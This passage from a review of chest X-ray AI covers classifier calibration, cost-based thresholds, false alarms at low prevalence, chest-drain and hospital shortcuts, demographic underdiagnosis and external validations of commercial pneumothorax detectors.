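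When a classifier moves between hospitals, its calibration can improve for one finding and worsen for another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that when a ResNet trained on CheXpert moved to MIMIC-CXR, its ECE improved from 0.080 to 0.022 for pneumothorax but worsened from 0.100 to 0.181 for pleural effusion. The average of the two barely changed. The paper suggests that a higher prevalence of pneumothorax, 5.9% against 3.5%, happened to offset an existing error. A difference of 2.4 percentage points is too small to explain the whole improvement, so the scores probably shifted as well.

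### Temperature and Platt scaling

A hospital or developer with labelled images can learn the correction from them. Temperature scaling divides each finding's z, the number that goes into the sigmoid, by a constant T. Platt scaling fits two constants, a and b:

Temperature: p = sigmoid(z / T)

Platt: p = sigmoid(a z + b)

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which helps if the classifier is too confident in both directions. It cannot correct scores that are all too high. If a weighted loss has turned a true risk of 1% into a score of 50%, z is 0, and the score stays at 50% at any temperature. Platt scaling can fix this because adding b multiplies all the odds by the same factor. To undo a weight of 99, b would be −log 99, or about −4.6. Godau and colleagues also found that temperature scaling alone could not handle a change in prevalence, and added a constant like b.

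Temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Liang and colleagues tried it on four networks and four medical image datasets, and it cut the average ECE from 0.101 to 0.043. But for DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, which was already well calibrated, the ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.081. Seelaboyina and Khan had better results with Platt scaling, which they fitted separately for each finding and each of five networks. It reduced the ECE of the combined scores from 0.397 to 0.013 and left the AUROC almost unchanged. The images used to fit the scaling came from the same hospital as the test images, which is the easiest case.

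The number of positive cases limits how precisely anyone can fit these constants. Even if a is known, the standard error of b is at best about 1/√n, where n is the number of positives. With 10 pneumothoraces, the 95% interval for the corrected odds runs from about half to nearly twice the estimate. With 100, it extends roughly 20% either way. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a hospital would have to label about 100,000 ordinary X-rays to find 100 cases. It could collect known cases instead, but it would have to correct for the artificial prevalence of that sample.

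In Goto's experiments on public benchmarks, correcting each label separately made results worse where positives were scarce. When a finding has no positives in the calibration data, leaving its inflated scores uncorrected while correcting the others can make it outrank every other finding. Goto replaces those scores with the finding's overall prevalence.

A calibration method that works well at one hospital may not work well at another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared seven calibration methods on medical image-text models, including some for chest X-rays, and found that the methods' ranking on familiar data only weakly predicted their ranking on data from elsewhere.

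### What recalibration changes

Platt scaling with a positive a, temperature scaling and the prevalence correction all keep the images in the same order for any one finding, so the AUROC and average precision don't change. The flags also stay the same if the hospital adjusts the threshold to match the new scores. In *Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?*, Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2021) saw this in practice with tuberculosis X-rays and photographs of the retina. Calibration significantly improved results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but made no significant difference once they had tuned the threshold.

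Calibration matters when a threshold chosen at one hospital is used at another. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained DenseNet-121 on NIH images, chose thresholds on those images and applied them to 720 X-rays from Stanford. Sensitivity for edema fell from 42% to 0.8%, and for an enlarged heart from 41% to 14%. The AUROC for both stayed above 0.82, so the network still ranked the images fairly well, but it almost never scored edema high enough to flag it.

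A change in prevalence alone would not have lowered the sensitivity, which is measured only in patients who have the finding. The Stanford images with edema must have scored lower than the NIH images with edema. Some may have been milder cases, since panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford images and software labelled the NIH reports. The study provides little evidence about pneumothorax because the Stanford images included only 16 cases and a further test set from Vietnam included only 18.

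Chapagai and colleagues advise hospitals to re-tune thresholds on a local sample. Rafferty and Rajan consider this rarely possible in practice. A hospital without labelled images can at least run the software silently for a few weeks and set the threshold so that it flags a manageable share of images. This would show whether the classifier has stopped flagging a finding, but not how many cases it misses.

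The scores also need a common scale when one queue combines several findings. Suppose one X-ray has a 20% risk of pneumothorax and another has a 5% risk of free air in the abdomen. If training used a weight of 20 for the first finding and 999 for the second, the scores would be 83% and 98%, and the less likely finding would go first. Using the same weight for both would have kept them in order of risk. A hospital may still want free air to go first because it is dangerous, but it should make that choice openly, for example by multiplying each calibrated probability by the harm a delay would do.

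### False alarms when a finding is rare

Positive predictive value (PPV) follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity gives these results on 10,000 X-rays:

| Prevalence | True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
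| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of true positives falls a hundredfold. To keep the positive predictive value at 15% when the prevalence is 0.1%, the specificity would have to rise to 99.5%.

Precision can therefore be higher on a public test set than in daily work. In Seelaboyina and Khan's test set, 10.4% of the images had a pneumothorax label. One combination of five networks found 61% of these images with a precision of 41%, which implies a specificity of about 90%. If prevalence were 1% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

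### Setting the threshold from costs

Let C_M be the cost of a missed case and C_F the cost of a false alarm. For an image with a calibrated probability p, not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_M and flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging should be 1/51, or about 2%. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two were equally bad.

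A common shortcut is to weight positives by w in training and keep the threshold at 0.5, which is equivalent to treating a miss as w times as bad as a false alarm. If the weights are chosen to balance the classes, w is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%, whether the finding is an emergency or a harmless variation.

The other shortcut is to choose the threshold with the highest F1, as Mosquera and colleagues, Seelaboyina and Khan, and Chapagai and colleagues all did. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the cases and the flags. Flagging another image raises F1 only if the image's probability of showing the finding is more than half the current F1. Seelaboyina and Khan's combined networks had an F1 of 0.49 for pneumothorax, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.25. At that threshold, a missed pneumothorax counts as only three times as bad as a false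 alarm.

Real classifiers give imperfect probabilities, so a hospital can compare several thresholds on its own patients by adding up the errors at each one, weighted by seriousness. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 X-rays, where a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as 50.

| Choice | Cost at 1% prevalence | Cost at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 500 | 50 |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 100 | 55 |
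| 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 160 | 25 |

At 1% prevalence, the more sensitive setting is best. At 0.1%, it is worse than no flagging, and the stricter setting halves the harm. A vendor's default threshold may therefore suit an intensive care unit but be harmful in an outpatient clinic.

The relative harm of a missed finding and a false alarm is a clinical judgement that depends on how the hospital uses the flag. Both errors do less harm if the software only reorders the queue than if it replaces the radiologist, and the ratio between the two harms may also differ. Each additional false alarm also does more harm as flags accumulate, because the order of the queue is no longer useful when most images are marked urgent.

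### False alarms across many findings

Each finding the software checks for adds false alarms. If it checks for 14 findings with 95% specificity for each, an X-ray with none of them would get an average of 0.7 false flags. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. To hold that chance at 5%, the specificity for each finding would have to be about 99.6%.

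Chapagai and colleagues' results are close to this calculation. Their DenseNet-121 raised 19,862 flags for 12 findings on 21,834 NIH test images. Of these, 64% were false, or about 0.6 false flags per image, although specificity averaged about 95%. The flags tended to fall on the same images. In the half of the patients for whom the paper gives a count, 4,779 X-rays had at least one flag, and these averaged nearly two flags each. Some of the flags counted as false were probably correct, since the NIH labels miss real findings.

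Keeping only the half of the flags with scores furthest above their thresholds lowered the share of flags that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the hospital and the network. A hospital can reduce the number of false flags that affect its queue much further by letting only urgent findings change the order. Most of the 12 findings in that study, such as scarring or a thickened pleura, would not justify moving an X-ray to the front even if every flag were right.

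## Chest drains and other misleading cues

A shortcut is a cue that often appears with a finding in the training data but is not the finding itself. For pneumothorax, the best-known shortcut is the chest drain. Doctors often insert a drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax and then take follow-up X-rays, so many images labelled as pneumothorax show a patient who already has a drain. The drain is easier to see than the edge of the lung, and a network can reduce its training loss by learning to recognise the drain.

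A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax poses a serious problem for triage. An early report usually matters less for a patient with a drain, who is already under treatment. A flag could most help patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who therefore have no drain. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warned that a network that had learned this cue might miss pneumothoraces in an emergency department because the patients had no drain.

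### How a good average can hide untreated patients

Suppose a test set has 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 80 of which show a drain. Another 900 X-rays have no pneumothorax, but 45 show a drain that doctors put in for another reason, such as a pleural effusion. A program that detects drains perfectly but cannot detect pneumothorax scores every image with a drain 1 and the rest 0.

| Pneumothoraces | Number | Flagged | Sensitivity | AUROC against the 900 others |
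|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80 | 80 | 100% | 0.975 |
| Without a drain | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.475 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.875 |

Ties count as half in the AUROC. The overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' values, weighted by group size: 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.875. The program misses every untreated patient, but it looks useful because its specificity is 95% and its AUROC is close to the 0.889 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for CheXNet.

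### Tests with and without drains

Real networks do learn something about the air itself. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured how much worse one network does when the patient has no drain. "Hidden stratification" is the paper's term for groups within a class that its label does not distinguish, and on which a model may do badly without anyone noticing. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a copy of CheXNet and saw that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found that 80% had one. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

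Wrong labels may explain part of this gap. In Oakden-Rayner's earlier audit, only about 60% of the pneumothorax labels were correct in patients without a drain. If the other 40% were ordinary images without a pneumothorax, the classifier would score them above other such images about half the time. A true AUROC of 0.95 would then be measured as 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The 60% figure is very uncertain, so this is only a possibility.

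*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) used better labels, with radiologists settling the diagnosis, and still found a gap. CheXNet had an AUROC of 0.914 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.816 on those without. Two other published networks also did worse without drains, scoring 0.787 and 0.890, against 0.844 and 0.940 overall. Only 39 of the 195 pneumothoraces had no drain, so an AUROC of 0.82 in that group has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way.

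Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and tested it on sets of 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the images without pneumothorax showed a drain, and the sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax images that did.

| Pneumothoraces in the test set | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 training images | NIH, 24,000 training images |
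|---|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as much data improved the network's performance on both groups but only narrowed the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.08. At the other hospital, the gap was twice as large, and the network did poorly on the patients who matter for triage.

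A gap of this kind does not prove that the network uses the drain. Doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces and observe small ones, so the undrained cases may be harder to see. False alarms are better evidence, because a network that relies on drains will also give high scores to patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of an ordinary network's false alarms were on images with a drain, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no part.

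Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained DenseNet-121 on 2,307 CheXpert images, selected so that 75% of the pneumothoraces had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. The AUROC was 0.995 when the test compared drained pneumothoraces with undrained patients who had no pneumothorax. It fell to 0.226 when the test compared undrained pneumothoraces with drained patients who had no pneumothorax. Difficulty alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5, so a value this far below 0.5 means that the network usually ranked the patient without a pneumothorax higher. The training mix was artificial, so the result shows how strong the shortcut can become, not how strong it is in a typical product.

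### Drains in newer image-text models

Training on images paired with reports has not removed the problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six contrastive image-text models without giving them labelled examples. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, using a precision-recall measure adjusted for prevalence. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax. The paper also cites *Mask of truth* (2024), in which models classified chest X-rays well even with the lungs covered.

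In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely. They left its image network, a ResNet-50, unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, at successive depths. Each probe predicted pneumothorax from what the network had computed up to that point. On NIH images, the last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with a drain and 0.812 for those without.

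This small gap is less reassuring than it looks because Pedersen and colleagues apparently compared drained patients only with other drained patients, and undrained patients only with other undrained patients. The drain cannot help or mislead a program within either group, so even the drain-recognising program in the example above would score 0.5 in both. The scores were also too high in both groups, slightly more so for patients without a drain.

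The probes suggested where the drain might start to affect the calculation. Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence as the distance of a score from 0.5. Confidence stayed low in all groups up to the 13th of 16 blocks, then became higher for drained patients without a pneumothorax than for undrained ones. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found the same late rise for small, local objects. But scores of 0.1 and 0.9 count as equally confident on this measure, so it does not show that the drain raised the scores.

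Drain labels are another weak point in these studies. People labelled the drains in NIH images with a pneumothorax, but a network labelled the other images. It marked 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems very high, yet three of the five "no drain" images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected did show one. In the same test set, 63% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. If 63% also applies to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' images, their two AUROCs would average 0.88, which is closer to the 0.87 they reported overall than the 0.91 average that a share of 80% would give.

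### Hospitals and scanners as cues

A network can also learn where an X-ray comes from. Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia, which radiologists mentioned in their reports on 34% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. It could use the metal markers that radiographers place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital from most other regions.

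A classifier can score well on pooled data just by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A DenseNet-121 trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

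To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same size and overall share of pneumonia cases, varying only how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
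| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on X-rays from elsewhere. Only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the pattern is consistent. Developers who merge public datasets risk the same problem when a finding is common at one hospital and rare at another.

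Even within one hospital, a classifier could use the department where an X-ray was taken as a cue for disease. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted brightness. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41% against 33%.

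PadChest has a similar pattern for pneumothorax. Philips machines took about half of the training images that Pedersen and colleagues used, but 219 of the 248 with a pneumothorax. In the test set, predicting pneumothorax from the manufacturer alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73. The last MedCLIP probe scored 0.875 overall, 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on those from the other manufacturer. The overall score is higher than both of the others, which suggests that the probe benefited from distinguishing between the manufacturers, though the 0.852 is based on only four pneumothoraces.

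Other equipment can have the same effect. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes a search for groups of images on which a classifier for atelectasis did unusually badly. Among patients without atelectasis, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the checked images in the worst group and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% in the worst group and 99% in the best. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the cables as a sign of atelectasis.

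### Differences between groups of patients

Classifiers also miss more disease in some groups of people than in others. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public datasets and measured how often they gave "no finding" to patients who had one. In MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. The rates were again highest for women and younger patients in CheXpert, but in the NIH data they were highest for men and patients over 80, although the oldest group was very small.

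The groups with more misses generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would raise both kinds of error, so the networks must be calling these patients healthy too readily. They suspect the bias comes from the data, since doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups and the labels come from doctors' reports. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) responds that biases in the datasets make the cause hard to establish.

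Using a single threshold for everyone could produce the same pattern. Young patients have fewer findings, so a well-calibrated network gives them lower scores on average. At a common threshold, it will miss more of the ill ones and raise fewer false alarms among the healthy ones, even if it ranks young and old patients equally well. Consistent with this explanation, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that among patients the network classified as healthy, women and younger people were less likely than others to be ill. This explanation would affect the choice of remedy, but the missed patients would still wait longer.

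Setting a separate threshold for each patient group could even out the rates of missed findings, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that thresholds for small groups are unreliable, that the number of group combinations grows quickly, and that racial categories have no clear boundaries. They also argue that, in some cases, equal error rates would require making the software worse for one group.

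Later studies agree most about age. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the rate of missed disease in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Sourget and colleagues also found clear gaps by age in their six models, but smaller ones by sex and race. In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed the errors of ten leading CheXpert models on 700 radiologist-labelled studies. Age predicted errors in two to seven of the models, depending on the finding, while sex predicted errors in none. The researchers suggest that differences by sex in earlier studies may have come partly from errors in report-derived labels.

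None of this directly measures who is more likely to have a pneumothorax missed. The evidence on that question concerns sex. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found higher AUROCs for women, whereas earlier studies had found lower ones. One suggested cause was that breast tissue degrades the image, which *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) set out to test. *Slicing Through Bias* offers a simpler explanation, that men and women in its datasets had drains at different rates. Equalizing those rates in the test set seemed to remove most of the gap. A hospital that saw a difference between men and women might therefore need to fix the drain shortcut first.

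### Correcting for a known cue

Once developers know that drains mislead a network, they can label the drains. Graf and colleagues trained one network to recognise drains and several others to recognise pneumothorax. Their combined pneumothorax score had an AUROC of 0.948 on X-rays without drains and 0.960 on X-rays with them, so the gap in performance had almost disappeared.

Cropping the image to the lungs was part of the method, but it cannot be the whole explanation because the drain lies inside the chest. A version that used only patches from the top and bottom of the lungs still scored 0.878 without drains and 0.946 with them. A segmentation network, which learns from outlines of the air, scored 0.927 without drains and 0.919 with them. A network trained on whole-image labels can learn to rely on the drain because, unlike outlines, those labels don't mark which pixels matter. Outlines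 also take much more work to produce.

Graf and colleagues then used the drain detector to exclude treated patients. They searched 20,000 studies for those in which the software detected a pneumothorax but no drain, and the report did not mention a pneumothorax. They found 62, a manageable number to review, and a radiologist confirmed nine as missed cases. Nobody checked the other studies, so the number of cases that both the software and the radiologists missed is unknown.

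Kina and Petersen correct the network's scores without changing the network. They treat patients with and without drains as if they came from two hospitals with different prevalences of pneumothorax, and adjust both sets of scores to a common prevalence. Suppose 75% of training images with a drain and 25% of those without one show a pneumothorax, and the common prevalence is 50%. A score of 0.60 for a patient with a drain corresponds to odds of 1.5, which the correction divides by 3, lowering the score to 0.33. A score of 0.40 for a patient without a drain corresponds to odds of 0.67, which the correction multiplies by 3, raising the score to 0.67 and ranking this patient above the one with the drain.

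They compared this with retraining only the last layer on data balanced between the groups, a common form of reweighting. They also tried the correction on MedImageInsight, a large medical image model.

| Network and remedy | AUROC when the drain points the right way | AUROC when it points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, no remedy | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet-121, last layer retrained | 0.806 | 0.452 |
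| DenseNet-121, scores corrected | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedImageInsight, no remedy | 0.899 | 0.640 |
| MedImageInsight, scores corrected | 0.731 | 0.895 |

The correction worked better than retraining the last layer, but for MedImageInsight it lowered the scores of patients with drains too much. The test set had only 25 images of each kind, so chance could move an AUROC of 0.73 by about 0.14 in either direction. Using the correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

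For triage, this remedy is also limited because it changes how patients with drains rank relative to those without, but normally not the order within each group. A patient with an untreated pneumothorax no longer waits behind patients with drains, but the software is no better at picking out that patient from others without drains, since that requires changes to the training.

Zhao and colleagues used an AI coding agent to reduce a pneumothorax classifier's reliance on chest drains, a problem a clinician had pointed out. The agent wrote and ran code to train a drain detector on a small set of labelled images, apply it to ChestX-ray14, and balance the training images across the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. It also added adversarial training, in which a second part of the network is trained to predict the drain from the image features, and the main part is trained to produce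 features that make this harder. The correlation between drains and pneumothorax predictions, after allowing for the true label, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that were in patients with drains fell from 40% to 19%.

The AUROC for images without a drain also rose:

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR, a public competition dataset | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam | 0.873 | 0.963 |
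| Nagoya, Japan | 0.701 | 0.898 |

These gains are the most relevant for triage because they concern patients without drains at hospitals that supplied no training data. The first row is an exception. According to Graf and colleagues, the competition's images came from ChestX-ray14, so the network may have seen some of them in training. Zhao and colleagues used the detector's drain labels in every test set without checking them by hand, and did not test which of the changes helped.

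The network is still not very accurate. According to the agent's user guide, the default threshold gives a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 85% for patients without a drain. If 1% of these patients had a pneumothorax, about 4% of the flags would be correct.

### Looking for unknown cues

All these remedies depend on someone noticing the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such problems. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but this is slow and misses any subgroup they forget. A radiologist can look for patterns in the errors, which is how the drain problem was found, but may miss a rare subgroup. Software can group the images automatically. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothoraces by the network's internal features, 17% of those in a cluster with many errors had drains, against 84% in one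 with few errors. The same method failed to separate the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

Testing by age, sex and other recorded details is easier, but hospital records may not contain the cue that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that reweighting methods usually assume that developers already know the groups or can approximate them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering may also miss a difference in image quality that is causing errors, because training encourages a network to leave irrelevant variation between images out of its internal features.

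## Accuracy of pneumothorax detectors on new patients

Most hospitals buy a finished product whose maker has already fixed the network and usually the threshold. The most useful evidence about such a product is an external validation, a test on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. In these tests, sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 54% to 94%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between products, but much of it comes from the researchers' choice of patients and reference standard.

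### Tests of finished products

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax* (Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues, 2022) tested Annalise's triage software on 985 X-rays from four American hospitals. Of these, 435 showed a pneumothorax, including 128 with signs of tension. Two chest radiologists labelled every image, and a third read those they disagreed on. The software had a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0%. Annalise paid for the study and employed three of its authors. According to Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*, the company also helped design the study and prepare the manuscript.

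In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested four AI products, at the makers' own thresholds, on chest X-rays from 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals. Two or three chest radiologists labelled the images and could consult each patient's earlier and later scans. They found pneumothorax in 78 patients (3.8%). Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* lists the products as Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgencies, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion.

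The detectors' sensitivities for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%. Their positive predictive values ranged from 56% to 86%, compared with 96% for the radiologists, according to *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists had side views, earlier images and clinical information, none of which the software received.

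Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on supine X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. They used CT scans taken within six hours of the X-rays as the reference standard. They counted each side of the chest separately, which gave 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without. Sensitivity was 61.0% and specificity 94.3%.

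Dal and Kaya, whose 15 doctors were discussed earlier, also tested software. They trained a model on about two-thirds of their 152 images and tested it on 38 others from the same hospital, so their study is not an external validation. The table includes it because it shows most clearly how a test set can mislead. The last column gives what the positive predictive value (PPV) would be if 1% of patients, or of sides of the chest, had a pneumothorax and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

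| Study | Pneumothoraces | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the test | PPV at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis and colleagues | 435 of 985 | Panel, X-ray only | 94% | 92% | 90% | 11% |
| Plesner and colleagues, four products | 78 of 2,040 | Panel with other scans | 63–90% | 96–100% | 56–86% | 24–61% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 114 of 454 sides | CT | 61% | 94% | 80% | 10% |
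| Dal and Kaya | 19 of 38 | CT | 100% | 89% | 90% | 9% |

The rows are a poor guide to which product is best, because each study had different patients. Testing many products on the same images gives a fairer comparison. Carey's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* describes such a test, which Nash and colleagues at Oxford University Hospitals presented in December 2025. They ran nine products approved for sale in Europe on 394 X-rays, with two radiologists and an arbiter setting the reference standard. Sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, and the lowest specificity was about 80%. Part of the spread may come from the thresholds, but a hospital using the least sensitive product could miss nearly half the pneumothoraces that radiologists can see.

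A favourable study design can also produce a good result. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025) tested TRIA, a Brazilian triage product, on 1,045 X-rays from a teaching hospital in São Paulo and found an AUROC of 0.955 for pneumothorax. The team calls the study independent in its subtitle, but NeuralMed, which makes TRIA, paid for it and employs at least three of the seven authors. The team selected normal X-rays whose reports described them as normal, and abnormal ones whose reports contained keywords such as "pneumothorax", which leaves out many doubtful cases. It also required a side view, which very sick patients seldom have. A language model extracted the labels from the original reports, so a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed counted as absent.

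TRIA's classifier shrinks each image to 75 × 75 pixels. At that size the line at the edge of the lung almost disappears, so the software probably relied on large pneumothoraces or on cues other than the line.

### Enriched test sets and easy cases

Pneumothorax is rare, so researchers often enrich a test set by combining known cases with a similar number of images without pneumothorax. Sensitivity is calculated only from the images with pneumothorax and specificity only from those without it, so changing the size of either group need not distort these measures. But the positive predictive value depends on the ratio the researchers chose.

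Dal and Kaya kept all 76 confirmed pneumothoraces from their 51,326 emergency X-rays, but only 76 of the other 51,250 images. Their model raised two false alarms on the 19 test images without a pneumothorax. At that rate it would raise about 5,400 across all the department's X-rays, and even if it found all 76 cases, only 1.4% of its flags would be correct, compared with 90% in the test. The 95% confidence interval for specificity is 69% to 97%, which corresponds to between about 1,500 and 16,000 false alarms, so 19 images are far too few to predict the workload.

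Prevalence also differs within a hospital. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient X-rays from a German university hospital, all taken upright. A pneumothorax was visible on 12.5% of the inpatient X-rays and 2.5% of the outpatient ones. Software with the sensitivity and specificity that Hillis and colleagues found would have a positive predictive value of 63% for the inpatients and 23% for the outpatients. Plesner's team advises hospitals to find out how common and how severe the disease is among their own patients, and to change the threshold after installation if necessary.

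A detector's sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new hospital only if the patients there, both with and without pneumothorax, resemble those in the test. In Tokyo, CXR-AID found 97% of large pneumothoraces and 45% of small ones. About 30% were large, so its overall sensitivity was 61%. If 80% had been large, its sensitivity would have been 87%.

Easy negatives similarly raise specificity. Among X-rays without a pneumothorax, the four products in Plesner and colleagues' study correctly classified 99% to 100% of those with at most one finding, but only 96% to 99% of those with four or more. At the study's pneumothorax prevalence of 3.8% and a sensitivity of 80%, a fall in specificity from 99.5% to 96% would lower the positive predictive value from 86% to 44%.

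Rudolph and colleagues found that sensitivity can vary widely between groups of real patients, although for a different finding, pleural effusion. At the maker's default threshold, one product detected 76% of effusions in inpatients but only 47% in outpatients, probably because sicker patients had larger effusions.

The reference standard can also remove hard cases. Hillis and colleagues started with 500 X-rays whose reports described a pneumothorax, but their panel confirmed fewer than 500 cases. They suggest that the original radiologists knew the patient's history or had seen a CT scan, whereas the panel saw only the X-ray. Some of the rejected cases were therefore probably real but faint, and missing them did not lower the software's measured accuracy.

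Many earlier tests had an easy mix of patients, with few emergency X-rays, which radiographers often take in poor conditions, according to the radiologist Francesco Rizzetto, quoted in Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets*. His team tested a product on patients with a suspected pneumothorax and used CT as the reference standard. In Monti, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic performance of an artificial intelligence model for the detection of pneumothorax*, human readers had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 85%. The software missed significantly more cases than the readers did but raised fewer false alarms.

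### Small, large and tension pneumothoraces

Every study that reports results by size found that software misses mainly small pneumothoraces.

| Study | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Hillis and colleagues | 87% (under 2 cm on the X-ray) | 99% (2 cm or more) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 45% (up to 35 mm on CT) | 97% (over 35 mm) |

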